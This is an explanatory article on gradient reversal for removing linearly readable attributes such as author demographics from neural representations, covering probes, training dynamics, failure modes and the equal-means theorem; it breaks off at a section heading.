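# Gradient reversal for removing linearly readable information from neural representations, and how it fails

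## Representations, probes and the reasons for removing an attribute

Gradient reversal trains a neural network so that its internal representation of an input carries as little information as possible about a chosen property of that input. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* to help networks trained on one source of data work on another. Other researchers later used it to hide attributes such as the race or gender of a text's author. Its only unusual part is a layer that flips the sign of the gradient as it passes back through the network. Checking whether the property has been removed is harder, partly because "removed" can mean several things.

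### A tweet classifier

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) built a network that predicts whether a tweet's sentiment is positive or negative. They collected tweets containing happy or sad emojis, deleted the emojis and used them as the labels. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation. Each tweet also had a label for its author's demographic group, non-Hispanic Black or non-Hispanic white. An earlier model had inferred this label from the author's location and choice of words, so it is a rough proxy for the group and follows dialect closely.

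The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input x (here, a tweet) into a representation h (here, a list of 300 numbers). A small classifier then computes the prediction y from h alone, without access to the tweet. The main task is predicting sentiment, and the attribute z is the tweet author's group. If h contains no information about z, nothing computed from h alone can contain any, so people who want a decision not to depend on z try to remove information about z from h.

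Training determines what the 300 numbers in h represent. It adjusts the encoder until h is useful for predicting sentiment, and any other information that ends up in h is a by-product. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that each group wrote half of the positive tweets and half of the negative ones, so knowing the group didn't help predict sentiment. Even so, a classifier with one hidden layer predicted the group from h with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

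### Probes, loss and chance

A classifier that predicts an attribute from a representation is a probe. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The output p is the probability the probe assigns to z = 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 1 gives about 0.73, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The points where the total is 0 form a flat surface through the 300-dimensional space, and the probe predicts one group on each side of it. Linear probes are now a standard tool. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), people increasingly use them to monitor language models for toxicity, truthfulness or deception.

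To train a probe, one chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a single tweet this is −ln of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, or in full:

loss = −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]

A probe that outputs p = 0.73 has a loss of 0.31 if z is 1 and 1.31 if z is 0, and the loss is larger for more confident mistakes. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every tweet has a loss of −ln 0.5 = ln 2 = 0.693 whatever the labels are. When the two groups are equally common, no other constant output gives a lower loss, so 0.693 is the loss of a probe that has learned nothing.

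The figure changes when the groups are unequal. The best constant guess is then each group's share of the data, and *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes by formula, calls the loss of that guess the "trivially attainable loss". If 80% of authors belong to one group, this loss is about 0.50, and a probe that always guesses the larger group is right 80% of the time.

Chance accuracy is the accuracy of an uninformed guess, such as always giving the most common label, and a probing result is hard to interpret without it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on the representations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Their probe for named-entity labels (whether a word belongs to the name of a person, a place and so on) reached 93.5%, only 7.4 points above the 86.1% scored by always giving the most common label. Their probe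 for coarse parts of speech reached slightly less, 92.3%, but it beat chance by far more, since the most common label there scores only 31.8%.

A probe's accuracy can also be at chance when its loss is not. Suppose a probe on balanced data classifies exactly half the tweets correctly. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, its average loss is 0.41, well below the chance level of 0.693. Accuracy depends only on which side of one half each output falls, so chance accuracy is a weaker result than chance loss.

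A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer. It computes many weighted sums of h, applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each, and combines the results into a prediction, so the boundary between its two answers can curve. If one group's tweets sit at both ends of some coordinate and the other group's sit in the middle, a curved boundary can separate them but a flat one can't.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a long disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Several researchers prefer simple probes, because a complex one may memorise its training examples instead of reading information from the representation. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measure its accuracy. Others reply that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. A probe that is too strong can undermine a claim that an attribute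 is present, while the risk in claiming that it is absent is that the probe was too weak to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists "concluding that a property is not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

A probe's accuracy depends on when it is trained as well as how strong it is. An adversary is a probe trained together with the encoder, while the encoder is updated to make the probe's predictions worse. A fresh probe, which Elazar and Goldberg call the attacker, is trained from scratch on the encoder's fixed representations after the encoder's training has ended. Leakage is the fresh probe's accuracy above chance.

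### Why anyone would remove an attribute

A lender or an employer may want to make decisions that take no account of an applicant's race or gender. Leaving race and gender out of the data does not achieve this, because other inputs predict them, and free text predicts them rather well. Elazar and Goldberg had credit, insurance and hiring in mind, but used tweets because they knew of no public dataset for those tasks with the labels they needed. Language models have increased the concern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats it as well established that these models infer attributes of authors from text at scale.

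Researchers disagree about whether removing an attribute makes a model fairer. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe may be able to read a patient's group simply because the medically relevant features differ between groups, for instance when a disease is more common in one of them. Removing all information about the group then also removes some of the information needed for the diagnosis. They conclude that such removal is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

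Privacy is a stricter requirement because the concern is what anyone who obtains h could do with any probe, not only what one particular classifier does with h, as in the hiring case. Medical institutions increasingly share representations of images instead of the images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a data holder who releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. These representations may also contain information about whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. A participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had one could train a probe on their representations and apply it to other patients' representations.

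Gradient reversal came from a different problem. Ganin and colleagues give the example of someone who has labelled film reviews but wants to classify book reviews, which are unlabelled. Here the attribute z is whether a review is about a film or a book. A classifier that relies on features specific to film reviews will do badly on book reviews, so they train the encoder until a second classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of review.

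The idea rests on a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. It says that the error on the new source is at most the sum of the error on the old source, a measure of how well classifiers of a given family can distinguish the two sources, the combined error of the best single classifier for both sources, and some terms for limited data. Gradient reversal aims to reduce the measure of distinguishability, but it does not guarantee that a single good classifier for both sources exists.

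This use is still common. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies the method to audio clips, where the attribute is each clip's source dataset. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) apply it to X-rays from two hospital collections, using a small adversary whose layers they do not specify. A fresh linear probe could tell the collections apart with 98.9% accuracy before the method was applied and 85.0% after, where chance is 50%.

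Researchers who study how networks work remove attributes for a reason that has nothing to do with wanting them gone. They want to see what breaks. Elazar and colleagues asked whether BERT relies on parts of speech when it predicts a word, and called their test amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets the test out in four steps, which the figures for coarse parts of speech illustrate:

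- Check that the information is there. The linear probe's 92.3% settles this.
- Remove it and measure the main task. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%.
- Remove the same number of random directions, in case any damage of that size would have done the same. Accuracy fell only to 89.7%.
- Put the part-of-speech labels back and see whether the model recovers. After some retraining of the later layers, accuracy reached 97.3%.

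The random control makes the result persuasive because, without it, a large drop after removal could simply mean that the representation had lost too many dimensions.

### During training or afterwards

Gradient reversal removes an attribute during training by changing the encoder's weights, whereas post-hoc erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms the finished representations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses from every representation, and repeats the process with a new probe until no linear probe beats the majority guess. *LEACE* replaces this loop with a single formula. On the data used to fit it, the formula guarantees linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess.

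The choice between the two often depends on the purpose. The data holder in the X-ray example takes representations from a public model and does not want to retrain it, so a transformation fitted once is convenient. Elazar and colleagues rejected gradient reversal for amnesic probing because they wanted to study the original BERT, and retraining the encoder would have produced a different model. Someone building a classifier from scratch can let the encoder adapt to the main task and the removal together, though Ravfogel and colleagues describe this kind of training as notoriously hard. Post-hoc erasure may delete directions that were also useful for the main task, so Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the final layer afterwards to recover some of the lost performance.

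### Four claims about removal

If someone trains the tweet classifier with gradient reversal and reports that information about the author's group has been removed from h, they could mean any of the following.

1. The adversary is at chance. At the end of training, the probe that trained alongside the encoder predicts the group no better than a guess. This is a fact about a single probe.
2. No linear probe succeeds. Whatever weights one chooses, and however long a fresh probe trains, no weighted sum of the coordinates gives a lower expected loss than a constant guess. If the adversary was linear, this claim covers it along with every other linear probe. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had a hidden layer, as most published ones do, and then the two claims concern different kinds of probe.
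3. No probe succeeds, linear or not. This is stronger than the claim about linear probes, and amounts to saying that h and z are statistically independent. One successful probe refutes it, but no number of failed ones can prove it.
4. The model does not use the attribute. Its sentiment predictions do not depend on whatever information about the group h contains. This is a different sort of claim, because it concerns the classifier on top and not what a probe could read.

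If the third claim holds, a classifier that computes its prediction from h alone cannot use information about the group. But h can contain information about the group that the classifier does not use. As Barez and colleagues note, a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

People with different reasons for removal need different claims. A data holder worried about privacy needs the third claim, because the attacker chooses the probe. An employer worried about discrimination by one particular model may care mostly about the fourth. For transfer, the theorem requires only that classifiers of the family in use cannot distinguish the sources, which can be a much weaker condition than independence. Interpretability researchers test the fourth claim, and their test is meaningful only if the removal worked. If BERT still predicts words just as well,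 for example, they must know that the part-of-speech information was really gone before they can interpret the result.

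## How the gradient-reversal layer works

### Origin in image classification

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient-reversal layer so that an image classifier trained on one collection of pictures would work on another. The paper later became part of a longer one by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues.

In the first experiment, the labelled images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The unlabelled images were digits blended into patches of colour photographs. The attribute z was the collection an image came from. The adversary had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it was not linear. People can still read the blended digits easily, but a network trained only on MNIST classified 57.5% of them correctly. Gradient reversal raised this to 81.5%. A network trained on the blended digits with their labels reached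 98.9%, so gradient reversal closed 58% of the gap between the two networks trained without it.

The method failed when the labelled images were MNIST digits and the unlabelled ones were photographs of house numbers. It worked when the two collections were swapped, raising accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1%. Ganin and Lempitsky think this is probably because a network trained on the more varied house numbers already mixed the two collections in its representation, while one trained on MNIST kept them well apart.

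All these figures measure transfer to new images. To judge whether h still contained information about the source, Ganin and Lempitsky looked at the adversary's error and at two-dimensional plots of h, but did not train a fresh probe.

Ajakan, Germain and colleagues published the linear version the same year in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), training a network with one hidden layer against a linear adversary. Ganin and colleagues report this network's results on twelve transfers between kinds of Amazon review, such as from books to DVDs. It beat an ordinary network in nine, lost in two and tied in one, and its largest gain was 2.2 percentage points.

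### Two objectives in one loss

Write L_y for the loss on the main task and L_z for the adversary's loss on the attribute. Training pursues two objectives at once:

- The adversary's weights should minimise L_z.
- The weights of the encoder and the task classifier should minimise L_y − λL_z.

The number lambda (λ) sets how much one loss counts relative to the other in the encoder's objective. With λ = 1, a change to the encoder that raises both losses by the same amount leaves this objective unchanged. The goal of training is a saddle point, where changing either set of weights while the other stays fixed cannot improve that set's own objective.

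Standard software minimises one loss over all the weights, but here the two objectives disagree about the sign of L_z. The gradient-reversal layer R gets round this. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, and two rules define it:

forward: R(h) = h

backward: dR/dh = −λI

Here I is the identity matrix, so the second rule multiplies every coordinate of the gradient by −λ. No real function obeys both rules, because a function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore call R a "pseudo-function". It is easy to program, since the software lets one define the forward and backward passes separately. One loss is then enough:

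L = L_y(c(h), y) + L_z(a(R(h)), z)

where c is the task classifier and a is the adversary. The sign before L_z is a plus because the layer already supplies the minus. Ganin and colleagues print a minus here in their longer paper, although their update rules are correct. Code that followed the printed formula would train the adversary to be wrong and the encoder to help it.

Papers also differ in where they put lambda. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses the layer to reduce gender information in a model that scores job applicants. Its layer only flips the gradient's sign, and lambda multiplies L_z in the loss. Lambda then scales the adversary's own updates too, so under plain gradient descent a small lambda also slows the adversary's training.

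If the network had no adversary and were instead penalised for predicting z correctly, it could learn z and then output the wrong value, according to 2019 reading notes on Raff and Sylvester's *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*. In gradient reversal, the adversary's weights always train towards the correct answer, so they soon correct this.

### One training step

A training step on one tweet, with the author's group as z, goes as follows.

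1. **Forward pass.** The encoder computes h from the tweet. The task classifier predicts the sentiment from h. The layer passes h on unchanged, and the adversary computes p, its probability that z = 1.
2. **Adversary update.** Backpropagation computes the gradient of L_z with respect to the adversary's weights. The optimiser steps against this gradient, which makes the adversary slightly better at predicting the group.
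3. **Reversed gradient.** Backpropagation continues from the adversary to h. On the way, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ.
4. **Encoder update.** At h, the reversed gradient adds to the ordinary gradient from the task classifier. Backpropagation carries the sum through the encoder, and the optimiser steps against it.

Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass. All the weights update at the same time, so the encoder's gradient is computed using the adversary's weights from before the update.

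Ganin and Lempitsky raised lambda during training according to the formula

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10t)) − 1

where t is the fraction of training completed. Lambda starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and is 0.99 by the halfway point. An untrained adversary produces a noisy gradient, and the low early values limit its effect on the encoder. In the longer paper, Ganin and colleagues add that only the encoder followed this schedule. The adversary trained at full strength throughout, to keep pace with the task classifier.

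Ganin and Lempitsky did not tune this schedule, and some researchers keep lambda constant instead. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares five constant values between 0 and 1, and Elazar and Goldberg also tuned a constant lambda for their tweet data.

### The push from a linear adversary

A linear adversary computes s = w·h + b and outputs p = σ(s). The chain rule splits the gradient of its loss with respect to h into three factors:

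dL_z/dp = (p − z) / (p(1 − p))

dp/ds = p(1 − p)

ds/dh = w

When one multiplies them, the p(1 − p) cancels:

gradient of L_z with respect to h = (p − z)w = (σ(w·h + b) − z)w

The layer turns the gradient (p − z)w into −λ(p − z)w. The optimiser subtracts gradients, so it pushes h by λ(p − z)w times the step size.

For example, let the representation be h = (1, 0.5), with λ = 1 and an adversary that has w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The tweet's author belongs to group 1, so z = 1. The adversary's score is s = 1, so it gives group 1 a probability of p = 0.731. The gradient of its loss with respect to h is (0.731 − 1)w = −0.269w, which the layer reverses to 0.269w, or (0.269, 0). A step of size 0.5 subtracts half of that from h, giving about (0.866, 0.5). The adversary's probability for the correct group falls to 0.704, and its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.35.

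The second coordinate does not move because w is zero there, so any information about the group in that coordinate remains after the step. If the same h had come from a tweet by an author in group 0, the push would have been 0.731 in the other direction, and h would have moved to about (1.366, 0.5).

Since p − z is a single number, it sets only how far a tweet moves along the line defined by w and in which direction. In a batch of 128 tweets with 300 coordinates each, all 128 pushes are therefore parallel. Tweets from group 0 move in the direction of w and tweets from group 1 move in the opposite direction, so the pushes change the difference between the two group means.

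The reversed gradient also shrinks to zero as w approaches zero. An adversary with w = 0 outputs the same probability for every tweet, and its reversed gradient is zero, even if a nonlinear probe could still predict the group from h.

If the attribute has k possible values, the adversary has a weight vector w_j and an output probability p_j for each. The gradient at h is then the sum of (p_j − z_j)w_j, where z_j is 1 for the correct value and 0 for the rest. The p_j sum to 1, as do the z_j, so the k coefficients sum to zero. The gradient is therefore a combination of differences between weight vectors, at most k − 1 of which are independent. With three age groups and 300 coordinates, all the gradients at h in a given step lie in a single plane.

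If the adversary has a hidden layer, the gradient still has the factor p − z, but the slope of s at h replaces w. That slope varies from point to point, so two tweets in different parts of the space can be pushed in different directions.

### From the push to the encoder's weights

The optimiser moves h by changing the encoder's weights. Ajakan and colleagues write out this step for an encoder with one layer of sigmoid units. Backpropagation multiplies each coordinate of the push by the slope of its unit, h_i(1 − h_i), before it reaches the weights. Units with outputs near 0 or 1 therefore respond very little, and h generally moves in a somewhat different direction from w.

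With more layers, a coordinate of h can change even if w is zero there. Suppose the encoder's last layer computes h₁ = r₁ and h₂ = 0.5r₁ + r₂ from two earlier units, r₁ and r₂, and the optimiser adjusts only the parameters below them. In the example above, the update lowers r₁ by 0.134. This lowers h₁ by the same amount and h₂ by half as much, so h ends up at (0.866, 0.433).

The encoder also uses the same weights for every tweet, so an update computed from one tweet changes the representations of others. The main task adds its own gradient, and the direction of w changes as the adversary learns. Over a whole training run, h can therefore move in many directions, even though the adversary's gradient at any one step lies along a single line.

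### Small pushes on the most revealing examples

The size of the reversed gradient is λ|p − z| times the length of w. The factor |p − z| is 0.01 when the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 when it gives the correct group only 0.01. The reversed gradient is therefore smallest for the tweets that reveal their author's group most clearly, and largest for those the adversary already misclassifies.

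This weighting suits the adversary, which learns most from its mistakes, but the encoder needs the opposite weighting. Easley and Farquhar (2025) write in an appendix to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that the proper gradient sizes for the two "vary inversely".

The problem is worst when the groups are easy to separate. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) warn in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that the adversary can converge quickly early in training, after which the gradient vanishes. In the worked example, the push on the tweet was 0.269 with w = (1, 0). If further training lengthened w to (5, 0), p would rise to 0.993 and the push would fall to 0.033, about an eighth as large. A very weak adversary also pushes very little, because w is short. The push on this tweet is largest when w is about (1.3, 0).

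A common remedy is to train the adversary on the true groups as before, but train the encoder to minimise the adversary's loss with each tweet's group label swapped. The encoder's gradient keeps the same direction, but its size is now proportional to the probability the adversary assigns to the correct group. When that probability is 0.99, the gradient is scaled by 0.99 instead of 0.01.

The evidence for swapping is mixed. Ganin and Lempitsky tried it and saw no significant improvement. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) combines it with alternating updates of the adversary and the encoder, and reports more stable training in some initial experiments, but still recommends trying both methods.

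### Predictions that flip

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the adversary wrong, but an adversary that is always wrong reveals as much about the label as one that is always right. In the worked example, suppose w stays fixed at (1, 0) while the encoder keeps updating. The first coordinate of h falls from 1 to 0.866, then to 0.717, and drops below zero on the sixth step. The encoder would ideally stop there, because the adversary's probability is about one half. But the reversed gradient is now nearly twice its original size, and it keeps growing as h moves further in the same direction.

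If the tweets from group 0 start at −1 and move the other way, the two groups swap places. The adversary then misclassifies every tweet, while a fresh probe with w = (−1, 0) classifies them all correctly.

An adversary that stayed up to date with the encoder would prevent this, because setting w to zero always gives the loss of a constant guess. On balanced data, an adversary loss that averages above 0.693 over a large sample is therefore a sign that the adversary is out of date. The loss on a single batch can exceed 0.693 by chance.

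A small model shows why keeping up is difficult. Let every tweet from group 1 have first coordinate m and every tweet from group 0 have −m, and let the adversary have a single weight w, with b = 0. With λ = 1 and learning rate μ, one step of gradient reversal is

w ← w + μqm

m ← m − μqw

where q = σ(−wm) is the probability the adversary gives to the wrong group. Squaring and adding gives

new (m² + w²) = (1 + μ²q²) × old (m² + w²)

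The point (m, w) circles around the origin and drifts slowly outwards. Each time m reaches zero, the two groups coincide and no probe can separate them. But w is then far from zero, so the next step pushes the groups apart again with their sides swapped, and training never settles at the solution.

A smaller learning rate slows the outward drift, since the growth depends on μ². Adding weight decay, which shrinks w a little at every step, turns the circle into an inward spiral if the steps are small enough. Real networks are far more complicated, but researchers have found related problems in them. *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) shows that standard optimisers can break the convergence guarantees of this kind of game, so training needs small learning rates and careful tuning. It proposes replacing these optimisers with more accurate numerical solvers.

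### Training towards uncertainty

Another remedy is to train the encoder to make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong. According to Tzeng and colleagues, an earlier method called domain confusion did this with a single-layer adversary. The encoder minimises the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and a target of one half for each group. For a linear adversary, the gradient at h is then (p − 0.5)w, which is zero when p is one half and has opposite signs above and below that value.

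The table compares the three objectives for a linear adversary. Each entry gives the push on h as a multiple of λ times the length of w. A positive entry means the push moves h away from the correct answer, and a negative entry means it moves h toward it.

| Probability given to the correct group | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Target of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
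| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Swapped labels give a strong gradient when the adversary is confidently right, but the gradient is still nonzero when the adversary predicts one half, so the groups can still change places. Tzeng and colleagues expect oscillation when the representations of both groups can move, because the adversary can respond by flipping the sign of its prediction. A target of one half fixes both faults, since it gives a strong gradient when the adversary is confidently right and none when it predicts one half. In the small model above, this target always moves m towards zero and leaves it there, provided the steps are small.

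In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) propose a similar method in which the encoder maximises the entropy of the adversary's output. To show why this is needed, they consider an attribute with three values, the first of which is correct. An adversary that outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) has the same loss as one that outputs (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), so gradient reversal scores them equally. But the first output gives one wrong value a higher probability than the other, which may be informative, and only the second output has maximum entropy.

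Maximising entropy also lets the encoder train on examples for which z is unknown, because its update needs no attribute labels. But it strengthens small pushes less than a target of one half does. With two groups and a probability of 0.99 for the correct one, the push is about 0.05 when maximising entropy, compared with 0.49 for the target of one half.

*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared gradient reversal with a uniform target for agents in unfamiliar visual surroundings. Gradient reversal was generally more effective across the paper's tasks, even though the uniform target is the better-behaved formula. It was also faster, because the uniform target needs separate backward passes for the adversary and the encoder.

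### An adversary that lags behind

How well the reversed gradient works depends on the current adversary. Every encoder update changes the distribution of h, so a w that separated the groups a hundred steps ago may no longer do so. The encoder then removes information along an outdated direction. The adversary's low accuracy suggests that the group information is gone, although a better-trained adversary would still predict the group well.

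One remedy is to train the adversary faster. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives its adversary, a network with two hidden layers, a learning rate five times that of the encoder. Another is to alternate between training the adversary for many steps with the encoder frozen and updating the encoder with the adversary frozen. Both remedies can make the first fault worse, since a well-trained adversary is more often confidently right and then gives the encoder only a small gradient. Alternating updates therefore combine well with swapped labels or a uniform target.

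Researchers disagree about whether alternating is worth the added complexity. Ajakan and colleagues considered training the adversary to convergence each time, but found simultaneous updates simpler and good enough. Easley and Farquhar were removing unwanted knowledge from language models with a transformer as the adversarial classifier, and found that separate phases worked better than gradient reversal. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) trains its encoder against two task classifiers instead of an attribute probe. A one-step version with gradient reversal matched its original three-step procedure at labelling the regions of an image.

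These comparisons measure how well the final model performs or how stably it trains. A method could do well on both and still leave the attribute readable to a newly trained probe.

### Main-task updates that help the adversary

Each encoder update combines two gradients, so it can help the adversary even though the adversary's gradient is reversed. Suppose the encoder has two weights, the gradient of L_y is (2, 1), the gradient of L_z is (1, 0), and λ = 0.25. The optimiser subtracts (2, 1) − 0.25 × (1, 0) = (1.75, 1), which lowers the first weight and therefore L_z. Any λ above 2 would prevent this here, but the value needed changes from step to step.

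Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, add a projection term that removes the part of the main-task gradient lying along the adversary's gradient. With g_y and g_z for the gradients of L_y and L_z with respect to the model's weights, the optimiser subtracts

g_y − proj(g_y onto g_z) − αg_z

where α plays the part of lambda. In the example the projection is (2, 0). With α = 0.25 the optimiser subtracts (−0.25, 1), so the first weight rises and L_z rises too. L_y still falls, but more slowly than before.

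For a small enough step, this update can't help the current adversary, but it doesn't correct for an adversary that lags behind. The projection also removes the main-task component even when that component would have raised L_z. Each step takes extra computation because the projection needs the two gradients separately, and the gradient-reversal layer provides only their sum.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary takes the model's output as input instead of a hidden representation. In their main experiment, the model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the adversary, a small logistic model, to infer the person's sex from that prediction and the true income label. They wanted to equalise the model's error rates for men and women.

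Without the method, the model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5% of the lower-earning women and 9.2% of the lower-earning men. With it, the figures were 6.5% and 7.0%. Among high earners, the model missed 44.9% of women and 36.7% of men without the method, and 44.6% and 43.5% with it. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates became more equal partly because the model made more mistakes about lower-earning women and high-earning men.

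The experiment compares the whole method with ordinary training, so it does not show how much the projection contributed. Zhang and colleagues also needed to raise α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and shrink the model's step size in inverse proportion to the number of steps, to get these results. They describe adversarial training as "often touchy", because badly chosen settings quickly make it diverge.

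## What a linear adversary can remove: the difference between class means

Even if none of these training problems arose and the adversary were always the best possible linear probe for the current representations, it could make the encoder remove only the difference between the class means. A class mean is the average representation of all examples that share one value of the attribute, such as all tweets by one group. Once the class means are equal, the best linear adversary sends back no gradient, however much the classes differ in other ways.

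### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor gives each example a score s = w·h + b, and a constant predictor is one with w = 0.

A loss is convex in the score if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. Cross-entropy is convex because the loss on a tweet with z = 1 is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which curves upward everywhere. Squared error is convex too. The error rate is not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat on either side.

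A representation h linearly guards the attribute z if, for every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. *LEACE* instead defines h as linearly guarding z if no other representation would give the best linear predictor a higher loss. The two definitions are equivalent because constant predictors are always available, so the best linear predictor never has a higher loss than the best constant predictor, and the two losses are equal when the representation is always zero.

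### The equal-means theorem

*LEACE* proves that the following statements are equivalent, provided that every value of z occurs and h has a finite mean:

- h linearly guards z.
- All the class means are equal.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z.
- Every linear predictor has the same average score in each class.

The proof is short when z has two values. Let π be the share of examples with z = 1, let m₁ and m₀ be the class means, and let m be the mean of all examples.

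**Equal means imply guardedness.** This direction uses Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number. With a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. For example, if two tweets with z = 1 get scores of 2 and −2, their cross-entropy losses are 0.127 and 2.127, which average 1.127. The loss at the average score of 0 is 0.693.

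1. Take any linear predictor and any convex loss. In class 1 the average score is w·m₁ + b, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss there is at least the loss at that score. The same holds in class 0 with w·m₀ + b.
2. Since m₁ = m₀ = m, both average scores equal the same number, c = w·m + b.
3. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least the loss of giving every example the score c. That is a constant predictor, and the best constant predictor does at least as well.

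**Guardedness implies equal means.** This direction needs only cross-entropy.

1. The best constant predictor gives every example the probability p = π.
2. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to w is the average of (p − z)h. With p = π, this is πm − πm₁, because the average of zh is πm₁.
3. Since m = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, the derivative equals π(1 − π)(m₀ − m₁).
4. If no linear predictor beats the constant one, the derivative must be zero. Both π and 1 − π are positive, so m₀ = m₁.

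The covariance between h and z is the average of zh minus πm, which equals π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀). This is the earlier expression with its sign reversed, and it is zero exactly when the class means are equal. If z has more than two values, the same argument applies to each value.

Together, the two directions show that testing cross-entropy is enough to cover all the other convex losses. If no linear probe beats a constant guess on cross-entropy, the class means are equal, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on squared error or any other convex loss.

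With some losses, a linear adversary may do no better than a constant prediction even when the class means differ. Suppose 80% of tweets come from the larger group, and one coordinate of h is 0 for half of all tweets and 1 for the other half. When the coordinate is 0, 70% of the tweets come from the larger group, and when it is 1, 90% do. The class means differ, and a linear probe can lower the cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.47. But the most accurate rule is still to guess the larger group every time, and a constant prediction also minimizes the hinge loss here, a convex loss common in older classifiers. Training against a linear adversary that uses this loss could therefore stop while the class means still differ.

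### Where the reversed gradient stops

Step 3 of the second proof applies directly to gradient reversal. When a linear adversary has w = 0 and the best constant b, its next step moves w in the direction m₁ − m₀. If the means are equal, w stays at zero. The reversed gradient is then zero too, so raising lambda from 1 to 1,000 has no effect.

The encoder minimizes L_y − λL_z. If the adversary is always the best linear one, L_z on balanced data can't exceed 0.693, the loss of a constant guess, and it reaches that value only when the class means are equal. All encoders with equal class means therefore have the same L_z, and their objectives differ only in L_y. If a nonlinear trace of the attribute lowers L_y even slightly, then of these encoders, one that keeps the trace has a lower objective than one that removes it.

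Training against a linear adversary rewards the encoder only for removing the difference between class means, though the encoder may happen to remove more. It could make the means equal by ignoring every word that reveals the author's group, which would also remove nonlinear information. It could also shift each group's representations until their averages match, which would leave any difference in spread or shape intact. The two solutions score equally well on the objective if they serve the main task equally well.

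Similarly, *LEACE* leaves open whether gradient-based training would encode the attribute in a completely nonlinear way if linear erasure were built into the network during training.

### Two attributes that survive equal means

For the first example, let h have two coordinates and take four equally common points:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| Class 0 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

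Both class means are (0, 0), so no linear predictor can reach a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.693. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in class 1 and −1 for every point in class 0, so a nonlinear probe can classify every point correctly.

Such a pattern could arise in the tweet classifier. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones, and the second is 1 for tweets containing a certain slang word and −1 for the rest. One group uses the word in all its happy tweets and none of its sad ones, while the other group does the opposite. Neither coordinate alone helps to guess the group, but the two together determine it. Real slang use is never this regular, and a weaker version of the pattern would reveal less about the group.

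The second example needs only one coordinate. Let both classes follow a normal distribution with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 3 in class 1. The means are again equal, so the best linear loss is ln 2. A probe that can use |h| does better, because values far from zero usually come from class 1. The two densities are equal where

e^(−h²/2) = (1/3)e^(−h²/18)

Taking logarithms gives h² = (9/4) ln 3, so the best rule is to guess class 1 when |h| exceeds 1.57. This rule is right for 60% of class 1 and 88% of class 0, or 74% overall.

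A linear adversary does not change either pattern, because an optimal one has w = (0, 0) in the first example and w = 0 in the second.

### Accuracy above chance with equal means

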